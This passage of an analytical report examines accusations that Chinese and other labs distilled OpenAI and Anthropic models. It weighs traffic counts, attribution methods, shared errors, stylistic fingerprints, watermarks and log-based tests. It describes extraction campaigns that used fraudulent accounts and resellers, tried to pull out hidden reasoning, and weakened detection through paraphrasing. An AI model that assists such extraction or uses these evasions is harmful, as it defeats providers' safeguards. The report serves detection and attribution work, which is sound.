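|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Aider-Polyglot (coding) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
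| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Even if DeepSeek's account is false and the first examples came from OpenAI, they can't have added much to R1's final scores in mathematics and science. The finished R1 scored only 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on the mathematics test, and 4.3 points lower on the science test. The first examples initially lowered the mathematics score, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small size of the set.

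A teacher model could have made more difference on the other two tests, where the finished R1 beat R1-Zero by 41 and 63 points. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, but some followed the broader round of fine-tuning, which included examples from V3's data. If DeepSeek benefited from an American model's replies, it probably did so more in coding and everyday requests than in the mathematical reasoning that made R1 famous.

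This comparison has limits. OpenAI's models still influenced R1-Zero, because its base model was trained on web pages that contained their answers. DeepSeek says that the mathematics and code in its pretraining data included many reasoning traces, and that these helped the base model produce plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could improve. Anyone can download R1-Zero and test it, but outsiders must rely on DeepSeek's account of how it was trained.

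The comparison also can't show whether OpenAI's traces sped up the research. DeepSeek might have studied them to learn what good reasoning looks like, then designed a training method that didn't use them. Training R1 from the base model reportedly cost $294,000, so even if stolen traces had halved that cost, DeepSeek would have saved only $147,000. Avoiding several months of failed experiments would be worth far more, and that saving wouldn't appear in the cost of the final run.

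### How good each kind of proof is

The evidence in these cases varies a great deal in quality:

| Kind of evidence | Case | Strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's statement about itself | Grok, DeepSeek V3 | Weak | Text on the web can cause it |
| Likeness of style | Any suspected student | Weak alone | Text on the web can cause it |
| Insiders' accounts | Bard | Moderate | Outsiders can't check them |
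| Account records, described but unpublished | DeepSeek | Moderate | The accuser holds the records |
| Leaked internal documents | ByteDance | Fairly strong | They may be incomplete |
| Sworn admission | xAI | Strong | It may omit the details |

Similarity in style is slightly better evidence of distillation than a model's statement about itself, because researchers can measure it over thousands of replies instead of relying on one screenshot. But two models' replies could be similar for the same innocent reason.

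Account records can show directly that somebody collected a large number of replies. To show distillation, the provider must also link the accounts to a particular lab and infer what the lab did with the replies. Both steps require judgment by a company with a commercial interest in the answer. OpenAI's repeated and specific allegations, together with Microsoft's earlier suspicions, make it likely that people at DeepSeek used OpenAI's models in ways OpenAI forbids, but they don't establish that R1's reasoning came from OpenAI.

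Musk's admission is the most credible evidence because he made it under oath and against his own company's interest. The leaked documents about Project Seed come next, since ByteDance's employees wrote them for each other. The accusation against DeepSeek, which has the greatest political importance, therefore has weaker public evidence than the accusations against xAI and ByteDance.

Competitors almost certainly distilled OpenAI's models in this period. xAI did, by Musk's own account, ByteDance very probably did, and DeepSeek probably did in some form. The Bard case remains unresolved. The practice was not limited to Chinese labs or to labs short of chips.

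### Why no case yields a number of months

Stronger proof of the same kind would still not show how many months of a lead distillation erased. The xAI case has the best proof, but nobody can work out from Musk's admission how much later Grok would have reached the same scores without OpenAI's help. A complete record of DeepSeek's exchanges with OpenAI's models would show its prompts and the replies, but not which replies it trained on or how well it could have done without them.

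R1's release date also doesn't show how much of OpenAI's lead distillation erased. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Suppose that DeepSeek collected OpenAI's reasoning traces during those four months. If its own method was already working, R1 might have appeared in January anyway, and the traces erased none of the lead. But if the project was going badly until DeepSeek used the traces, R1 might otherwise have appeared in the summer, and they erased about six months. OpenAI's account records could look the same in both cases.

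## What providers' traffic records show

In 2026, American AI companies began publishing counts from their account records. These counts are the most detailed public evidence of how much Chinese labs have taken from American models, but it is hard to estimate even the amount of training data from a count of exchanges.

### Counts of exchanges and accounts

Anthropic published its first figures on February 23. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges to three Chinese labs, which it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, or about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek.

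The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report, are much larger. Anthropic said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February, and gave counts for five of them. The periods differ, so the table adds a daily average:

| Lab | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
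| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily average is more than three times Moonshot's. Anthropic did not say how it chose the periods. If it picked DeepSeek's busiest two weeks, the average exaggerates DeepSeek's usual activity. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, almost twice its average.

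The other two labs were SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller of American models so it could collect customers' exchanges. Anthropic gave no count for either lab.

On September 8 the NSA, CISA and FBI published the advisory that called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and lists the American models that each allegedly used. Its summary gives the scale as "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests", which is far less precise than Anthropic's figures. It also says that distillation gave the companies "significantly shorter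 AI development timelines", but not how much shorter.

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek used several American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Those models include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Most of the others also came out after the original R1, so DeepSeek could only have used them to train later versions.

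The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Z.ai, which gave up. The agencies may have had other evidence, but Fable 5 came out only about five weeks before K3. Even without these errors, the advisory would add little to what is known about quantities.

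On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of a distillation attack. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. By July 28, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. They were trying to make the model reproduce the reasoning that OpenAI hides from customers.

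OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of this activity to people working on Moonshot's behalf, and said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. It published no technical evidence for the link and told Johnson it was withholding further details for security reasons. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation", which leaves open whether anyone trained a model on the results.

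In November OpenAI said it was banning thousands of linked accounts a week, and sometimes tens of thousands, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) ("Mass account bans arrive as OpenAI fights distillation"). Outsiders can't convert these account totals into exchanges, because the number of exchanges per account varies widely. Anthropic's February figures work out at about 700 exchanges per account, while OpenAI's suspicious users in July sent an average of four prompts each over two days.

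The accused companies have said little about these figures. None of the six companies in the advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Both denied the allegations in general terms without disputing a particular count. Moonshot employees defended Kimi K3 in July by pointing to its release date and architecture, but they didn't address the account records either.

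### How a provider links accounts to a lab

A provider can see each request's content, arrival time and source network, as well as which account sent it and who pays for that account. When one customer uses many accounts, the accounts tend to share some of these details. Anthropic noticed that the accounts it attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods, behaved identically and sent traffic at coordinated times.

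The prompts can also reveal a distillation campaign. Many ordinary customers ask Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, but it is much more suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations of that request, all aimed at one narrow skill.

Such patterns show that the accounts are connected, but not who controls them. To identify the lab behind them, Anthropic compared network addresses and metadata, the technical information sent with a request, with information from other sources. It says it traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, and that metadata from others matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it relied on metadata and network evidence, and confirmed the timing against the company's public product plans. Other American companies had seen some of the same actors on their own services.

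Matching traffic to a named employee is stronger evidence than matching it to a product schedule, because several labs may be preparing releases at the same time. Even a match with an employee doesn't prove that the company organized a campaign. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's February traffic probably came from a small team that most of the company knew nothing about. Anthropic has not published the metadata, so outsiders can't check its description of these matches.

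Providers need several kinds of evidence partly because they handle so many requests. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic says its classifiers, programs that flag suspect requests, could block harmless ones in fewer than 0.1% of cases. At that rate, a billion harmless requests could still produce up to a million false alarms.

Resellers make attribution harder because a provider that knows an account belongs to a reseller still has to work out which customer sent each request. Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. In September it reported that some of the accounts Alibaba had used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, but it hasn't published an error rate, so it is hard to say how many of the 151 million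 exchanges attributed to Alibaba might have come from someone else.

### How much training data this could be

Lambert, writing in Interconnects, converted the February counts into tokens. Moonshot and MiniMax together made about 16.4 million exchanges, and he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens in each, which gives roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI's estimate of 100 billion tokens for MiniMax alone assumes 10,000 per exchange, the bottom of the same range.

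For comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 contained 20 billion tokens, and Lambert says a set ten times larger would be very reasonable. DeepSeek used only about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into its smaller Qwen models. So on Lambert's assumption, MiniMax and Moonshot collected enough to "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training.

The assumption about tokens matters a great deal, and neither Lambert nor Epoch had data on it. When an agent works on a coding task, its software usually sends the model the whole session so far with every new request. Suppose a session has 40 exchanges, and each adds 1,000 tokens of new text. The last exchange contains 40,000 tokens, and the average one contains

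$$\frac{1{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 40)}{40} = 20{,}500 \text{ tokens}$$

That is well within Lambert's range. But the whole session contains only 40,000 tokens of different text, or 1,000 per exchange. Someone who multiplied the number of exchanges by their average length would overstate the new text about twentyfold. The table shows the effect of the assumption, in billions of tokens:

| Campaign | At 1,000 tokens each | At 10,000 | At 25,000 |
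|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February count | 0.15 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Moonshot and MiniMax, February count | 16 | 164 | 410 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 | 1,510 | 3,775 |

If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax together collected somewhat less text than Olmo 3's fine-tuning set contains. If the average was 25,000, they collected about twenty times as much as that set. The useful amount may be smaller, because a student model usually learns to reproduce only the replies, and much of the text in agentic work is files and program output.

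The agencies' phrase "billions of tokens" provides a rough check on the figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange. Anthropic's five September counts total about 190 million exchanges, which at that length would be 1.9 trillion tokens from Claude alone, much more than "billions" usually means. The average exchange may contain far less than 10,000 tokens of new text, but the agencies may also have counted only part of the traffic or used the phrase loosely.

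A small amount of text can still be valuable. Lambert is probably right to call DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February count negligible, since some were for grading answers and rewriting politically sensitive ones. But the volume alone doesn't establish this, because at 25,000 tokens each the exchanges would hold almost as much text as the data used to train the small Qwen models to reason at length. OpenAI's 16,000 prompts would be a tiny set by any of these standards, though if they yielded complete hidden reasoning, a student model might learn far more from each than from an ordinary reply.

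### Exchanges that escape the count

Providers can only count what they detect. Lambert points out that the labs may have used Claude in ways Anthropic didn't track, and may have used other American models. DeepSeek's reported traffic rose from 150,000 exchanges in the February report to 12.1 million in two weeks of July. DeepSeek may have distilled far more by then, but Anthropic had also strengthened its detection during the year, which could explain some of the increase.

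In October, Anthropic said early results showed that its new safeguards had cut the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes. If Anthropic based that figure on traffic it had identified, the true fall could be smaller, because some labs may have found routes it hasn't noticed.

Labs can also get Claude's replies without sending any prompts. Anthropic says that some resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them to labs. The customer may have been a programmer who wanted help with a bug, so the prompt would not look like distillation. A reseller could also sell the same conversation to three labs. All three could then train on it, but Anthropic would have a record of only one exchange, which it might not have considered suspicious.

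### Exchanges that taught the student nothing

Other errors make the counts too high. Labs may have used some exchanges only to evaluate their own models. NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for its own software development. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems and study model architectures, in addition to distilling it. These other uses are not distillation unless the labs also trained on the replies.

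Several exchanges may produce only one training example. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Z.ai, and says Z.ai used most of them to clean up material it had already extracted. The number of finished examples was presumably much lower. Another lab sent over 12,000 requests to find out which prompts would make Claude reveal its reasoning, and most of those requests failed.

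Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, including almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and presented the replies as coming from its own Kimi model. Anthropic also says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Any exchanges it didn't save may have improved customers' opinion of Kimi, but could not have improved the model itself.

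Traffic records can sometimes show that a lab trained on the replies. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs, so Claude's conversations might contain direct evidence of training. Anthropic also states, without saying how it knows, that Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning into fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

The dates also make it hard to connect the count with those models. Alibaba released a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max in April 2026, but the 151 million exchanges took place between May and July, so they can't have helped to train the preview. If Alibaba distilled Claude for it, it used earlier exchanges, and Anthropic's September report doesn't give a number for those.

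Traffic records can't show how much the replies improved a model. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can deliver "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agentic work with fewer exchanges than the labs collected. Anthropic didn't publish the size of the gain, the number of exchanges or the size of the student model.

### Why the biggest distiller need not have the best model

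Judging by the reported counts, the labs that distil most don't seem to have the best models, though one might expect them to if distillation were the main reason for Chinese progress. From May to July, Anthropic attributed more than six times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot, but it was Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, that came within five points of Claude Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index.

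This is a fair objection to treating the number of exchanges as a measure of stolen ability, but it is much weaker evidence that distillation doesn't help. A lab with poor training data of its own has more reason to distil, so heavy use of Claude may mean that the lab started further behind. Suppose one lab's model would score 140 without distillation and another's would score 150. The first lab collects 100 million exchanges and gains six points, while the second collects 10 million and gains two. Distillation helped the first lab three times as much, but its model still scores lower, 146 against 152.

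Labs also differ in how well they use what they collect, and a lab that has learned to distill effectively from strong teachers may need fewer exchanges. Later exchanges in a large set probably add less than the first ones. Some of the traffic that Anthropic counted for Moonshot may also have come after K3 was finished.

A more informative study would follow each lab over time to see whether its models improve faster after it collects more outputs. It would need counts for the same months at every lab, including the months before each release. Anthropic's published figures cover too few months, and with only five labs it would be hard to separate the effect of distillation from that of other changes.

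### What outside reviewers could examine

The companies have good reasons not to publish their raw records. Anthropic found that the requests forwarded by Chinese labs contained names, email addresses, company documents and working passwords. Publishing the records would expose people who didn't know their requests had reached an American company. It could also help distillers learn how providers recognize them. So far the companies have shared technical information with each other, cloud companies and government authorities, but this doesn't let independent researchers check their claims.

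A provider could publish monthly token totals for each accused lab without exposing any customer, listing prompts and replies separately and counting repeated text only once. Anthropic could probably calculate these totals from records it already has. Outsiders could then see whether Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 16 billion tokens or 400 billion, and compare the timing of the traffic with the release of each model.

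To check the attributions, a provider could give a reviewer account records with the names removed. Some would come from the alleged campaigns and others from ordinary companies whose identities the provider already knows. The reviewer would apply the provider's method to all of them and count how often it attributes records to the wrong customer. The reviewer could then publish the error rate, which is now missing, without revealing the method.

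A confidential reviewer could also read a random sample of the attributed exchanges, after the provider removed personal details, and sort them by purpose, separating possible training examples from grades, tests and software. With 1,000 exchanges, the reviewer could estimate the share that produced possible training examples to within about three percentage points. Some requests would be hard to classify, because a question that tests a model can also make a good training example. The logged replies could later help researchers test whether a student model had learned from them.

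Anthropic could also release the research behind its claim of "significant uplift", which need not involve any customer data. If it published the student model's scores with and without training on Claude's replies, along with the number of exchanges, outsiders could begin to estimate how much a campaign of a given size improves a model. The result might not apply to a model as large as Kimi K3, but it would be more useful than another count of accounts for estimating how many months of a lead distillation erases.

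## Shared errors and style, and how AI text on the web confuses them

Providers' records show which replies a lab collected, but not which of them its model learned from. The finished model may hold some evidence of that. Anyone can question a released model and, if its weights are public, compute the probability it gives to any text. Researchers have used this access to look for signs of a teacher in a student's mistakes, strengths and style. But a model can pick up most of these signs from the public web, even if its developer never set out to copy anyone.

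### Shared mistakes

A wrong answer shared by two models is stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct answer, which each model may have learned independently. Examiners who suspect cheating compare mistakes for the same reason.

Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and every question has four options. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 640 questions and both wrong on 40. On a third of those 40, about 13, they would happen to pick the same wrong option, so they would give the same answer to about 653 questions in all. Now suppose they are actually both right on 700 questions and both wrong on 100, and that they pick the same wrong option on 60 of the 100. They agree on 760 questions, 107 more than their accuracy predicts. As a share of the largest possible excess, this is

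$$\kappa = \frac{760 - 653}{1000 - 653} \approx 0.31$$

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of agreement between two models. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means that they always agree. The measure can also account for the probability each model gives to every option.

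A simpler measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions they both miss. In the example it is 60%, against 33% by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also found an average of 60% among 71 real models that had answered 14,042 four-option questions. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, against 13% by chance. Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than expected by chance, so a high figure for one suspicious pair means little by itself.

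Accuracy explains much of this agreement. In the set of 71 models, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than others did. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 13 points more often. The effects were closer in the larger set, at about 7 points for a shared company and 5 for accuracy. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group. They also found that models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 are both close to the frontier, so we should expect them to share many errors even if neither learned from the other.

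Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to keep distillation from distorting the trend toward similar errors. But companies also distil each other's models, so some of that trend may come from shared teacher models. A distilled model could then look normal beside its peers only because many of them were distilled too.

*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), a particle-physics paper, includes the control that these language-model studies lack by comparing each student trained with a teacher to the same student trained without one. In all 30 student-teacher pairings, the distilled version repeated more of the teacher's mistakes than the version trained alone. When two teachers disagreed about a case, a student was more likely to make an error if its own teacher had made it. So students do inherit mistakes, at least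 when they are small classifiers that learn from a teacher's full probabilities. Nobody outside Moonshot can make the same comparison for Kimi K3, because they don't have a version trained without a teacher.

Even when two models make nearly all the same errors, the cause can be unclear. Kim and colleagues found that Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Two related Llama models agreed on 97%, so the higher figure may reflect a shared underlying model rather than distillation.

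### Similar strengths

A student should also be strongest where its teacher is strongest. Suppose a teacher scores 90 in coding, 80 in translation and 70 in physics, while a suspected student scores 75, 65 and 55. The student is 15 points weaker in each subject, but both models score 10 points above their own average in coding and 10 points below it in physics.

If a model's scores across subjects fall in the same order as the teacher's, that is weak evidence of distillation when there are only a few subjects. Three scores can fall in only six different orders, so an unrelated model would match the teacher's order one time in six. A longer list of tests makes a chance match less likely, but unrelated models can still have similar strengths because every lab wants to sell a good coding model and labs practise on the same well-known benchmarks.

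A student model does not exactly copy its teacher's profile of strengths and weaknesses. DeepSeek's small distilled models, for example, kept more of R1's ability in competition mathematics than in graduate-level science. Later reinforcement learning can change the profile further. This may have happened with GLM 5.1, which beat its alleged teacher at simulated break-ins.

Other traits may not pass on at all. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained an American open-weight model on the financial reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Flash. They had four other models score answers for censorship on a scale of 0 to 100. The teacher scored 45 points higher on questions that are sensitive in China than on matched questions about other countries. The student showed no such difference, much like the model it started from. The researchers work for CTGT,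 a company with an interest in reassuring American customers, but they published the test questions and the models. An investigator who looked only for DeepSeek's censorship would have missed this distillation.

Following profiles over time would be more informative. If a new Claude model were unusually good at some obscure task, and the next Kimi model gained the same skill while other labs' models did not, distillation would be a good explanation, though a published method or a purchased dataset could still produce the same pattern.

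### Style, and models that get their own names wrong

Models are easy to tell apart by how they write. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 replies each from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the source of new replies correctly 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. After they shuffled the words in every reply and retrained the classifier, its accuracy was still 88.9%. Its accuracy was 91.4% when another model had paraphrased the replies.

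Fine-tuning passes these habits on. Sun and colleagues trained the base versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on conversations written by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models' writing apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would score 50%. They also trained two copies of the same Qwen model, one on Llama's replies and the other on Gemma's, and the classifier could then tell the copies apart with 98.9% accuracy.

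This suggests a simple test: show the classifier a model it has never seen and find out which known model it resembles. But the classifier has to choose one of the models on its list. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's replies to ChatGPT. This fits Musk's later admission that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, but in the same test the classifier also tended strongly to attribute Claude's and Gemini's replies to ChatGPT. It attributed 56% of ChatGPT's own replies to Phi-4, a small Microsoft model trained on a great deal of synthetic data. Phi-4 is much more likely to have learned from text like ChatGPT's than the reverse, but the classifier's results don't show the direction of influence.

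Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, tested how models identify themselves as well as their style. They started with 50 prompts meant to make a model contradict facts about its identity, then had a program rewrite the most effective ones and try again. GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious answers. DeepSeek-V3 scored 25% under the strict scoring, which counts only false claims to be another known model. Qwen-Max often referred to Claude, while Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5 models mostly referred to GPT.

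Because GPT-4o mini scored the answers, Lee and colleagues checked samples by hand. Under a looser standard, 10% to 22% of the answers it flagged were false alarms, depending on the model. Under the strict standard, at most 4% were. These rates measure how often GPT-4o mini misjudged the answers it flagged, not how often the method is wrong about distillation.

Their other results suggest that the test doesn't detect distillation well. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model scored 21% before fine-tuning and zero afterwards. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fell from 29% to 8%, and before fine-tuning it misnamed itself more often than DeepSeek-V3 did. Lee and colleagues conclude that base models are more distilled. A simpler explanation is that a base model was trained on many web pages in which some chatbot introduces itself, and fine-tuning then teaches the model its own name. Labs also use a teacher's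 replies most during fine-tuning, so the misnaming tends to disappear just when the distillation happens.

A clean score is no more reliable. ByteDance's Doubao produced almost no suspicious answers, although the company had used OpenAI's service in developing an earlier model. ByteDance may have stopped by then, or it may have cleaned its data.

### Identifying the teacher

Even in controlled experiments, textual similarity alone is a poor guide to which model taught a student. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 students on the outputs of five possible teachers and then tried to match each student to its teacher. On ordinary measures of textual similarity, a true match scored higher than a false one only about 52% of the time. Using patterns of grammar, such as an adjective followed by a noun and a verb, they identified the right teacher in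 51% to 71% of cases, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got much better results by asking how a model had changed. They compare the suspected student $S$ with a reference model $R$, usually an earlier version of the same model. For each possible teacher they collect new replies and compute

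$$\text{score} = \ell_R - \ell_S$$

where $\ell$ is the average surprise per token, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to each token of the reply. Suppose the earlier version's average surprise was 1.30 on Claude's replies and 0.95 on Gemini's, and the new version's is 0.95 and 0.85. The new version still predicts Gemini's replies better, perhaps because they are simpler. But it has improved by 0.35 on Claude's and by only 0.10 on Gemini's, so Claude is the likelier teacher.

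Rawat and colleagues trained 19 students from known teachers, and the method identified the right teacher out of four every time. It also did so for seven published models that had openly learned from DeepSeek's R1, this time out of ten candidates. A harder problem is deciding whether any of the candidates was the teacher. For that, the leading candidate must beat the runner-up by more than some threshold. The table shows how often the method declared a teacher, both when the true teacher was on the list and when the researchers had removed it:

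| True teacher | Found when listed | Wrong model named, threshold set with this teacher's other students | Wrong model named, threshold set without this teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

In a real dispute, the teacher may be a new Claude model with no known students to use for setting the threshold. The last column covers that case, and its false-positive rate is 5 in 19, or 26%. Every student in these trials had learned from some teacher, so the figures also don't show how often the method would wrongly attribute a teacher to a model that never had one.

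The method works best when investigators have the teacher's reasoning traces. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, the method did not identify R1 as the teacher of any of the published students. OpenAI and Anthropic hide most of their models' traces, so outsiders usually lack them for the teachers that matter most.

Rawat and colleagues nevertheless tried it on disputed models. For DeepSeek's R1, the leading candidates were OpenAI's o1 and a preview of Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Because o1 writes unusually many characters from outside the basic English set, they also measured how much better a model predicts o1's text with those characters left in than with plain codes in their place, again relative to a reference model. The gap was 0.94 for R1, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 for four students trained on o1's answers and at most 0.04 for nine models that were unlikely to have learned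 from o1.

The reference for R1 was a much smaller DeepSeek model from an earlier generation, so that number reflects everything DeepSeek changed between the two, including the web pages it collected. Rawat and colleagues call these results preliminary. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which helped fund the research and is DeepSeek's main accuser.

### Marks planted in the replies

A provider can add a watermark to everything its model writes instead of relying on the model's natural habits. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) explains an early method in which a secret key sorts the possible next words into a green list and a red list, and the model slightly favors the green ones. If the lists are equal in size, about half of the words in unmarked text are green.

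Suppose a student model learned from marked replies and now picks green words 50.5% of the time. In 1,000 words, that means 505 green words instead of 500, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In a million words, it means 5,000 extra green words, which is ten times the usual random variation. Anyone can generate a million words cheaply with an open-weight model, so whoever holds the key can detect a very faint mark.

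*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) reports that watermarked text leaves clear traces in a student model trained on it, while the traces of ordinary AI text are hard to detect under realistic conditions. A later account of this work, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), reports that when no more than 5% of a student's fine-tuning data was watermarked, the student produced a result that a model not trained on watermarked text would produce by chance once in 100,000 tries. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) designs marks specifically to survive into students and tests them in mathematics, dialogue and code.

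A mark can also pass through grades. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the student received only the evaluator's numerical scores for its own answers, not any of the evaluator's writing. The evaluator biased the scores according to a secret code, and the student's answers came to reflect that code in their form and choice of method. The mark was still detectable after further training, though a deliberate effort to remove it weakened it. Such a mark might reveal when a model has been used as a grader, which is one of the ways Anthropic alleges DeepSeek used Claude.

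In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the European Union's AI Act. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), when several words would serve equally well, a key and the preceding few words determine the choice, which would otherwise be random. The watermark is sparser in factual text and code than in most other writing because the model often has only one good choice there. Chinese labs have reportedly targeted coding among other skills, so the watermark will be faint in some of the replies they value most.

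Claude's mark also came too late to help much in settling the current dispute. Models that Anthropic launched in the EU on or after August 2 carry it from the start, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, and older ones were to follow over the next few months. All the exchanges in Anthropic's published counts took place before August 2. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*, so it could already look for that mark in the Chinese open-weight models. Outsiders can't, because they don't have the key. Stellman found that most people could not test for Claude's mark either.

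Claude's watermark is the same for every customer, so it can't show that a lab collected Claude's replies on purpose. Customers publish what Claude writes, and a lab could absorb the mark from the web. To show deliberate collection, a provider would need to use a separate key for suspicious accounts.

### Testing a student against the provider's logs

A provider can run a much sharper test if it combines its records with a suspected student's public weights. For each logged reply to a suspicious account, it can give the same prompt to the same version of its model, with the same settings, and collect nine fresh replies. It can then compute the probability the student assigns to each of the ten. If the student never trained on the logged reply, that reply is one more draw from the same teacher and should be the most probable about one time in ten. If the student did train on it, it should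 rank first more often.

With 10,000 prompts, the logged reply would come first about 1,000 times by chance, with a standard deviation of 30. If it came first 1,150 times, that would be five standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance less than once in a million tries. The provider would know its false-positive rate in advance, without training any comparison models.

The test rules out most innocent explanations for a student model favoring the logged reply. The fresh replies also have Claude's style and mistakes, so learning these from the web would not make the student favor the logged one. A customer might have posted that reply online, but the provider could search for such cases and exclude them. The provider could also run the test on conversations from ordinary accounts to find out whether resellers had sold those conversations to a lab.

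No provider appears to have published such a test on its own records. Rawat and colleagues come fairly close, but they use fresh replies to public prompts, which can reveal a likely teacher but not whether a lab trained on particular logged replies. *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) reports a small trial of the idea, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the student. Single replies barely distinguished distilled students from independent ones, but combining the evidence from a whole set of replies separated them perfectly. The method needs comparison models that did not learn from the teacher, and its false-positive rate is about one divided by their number. A 1% rate would require about a hundred of them, which is feasible at 3 billion parameters but not at the size of Kimi K3.

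The test could easily miss distillation. In the same trial, the signal weakened when the student learned from paraphrased replies, and weakened further when a different model did the paraphrasing. A large lab may also train on a reply only once and then train on much more text from other sources. If the student learned from a teacher's judgment of the student's attempts, it may never have seen the teacher's replies. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) studied a related method, in which the teacher supplies probabilities for text that the student writes. It found that tests based on fixed reference answers often missed the signs of training, and that new text written by the student revealed more.

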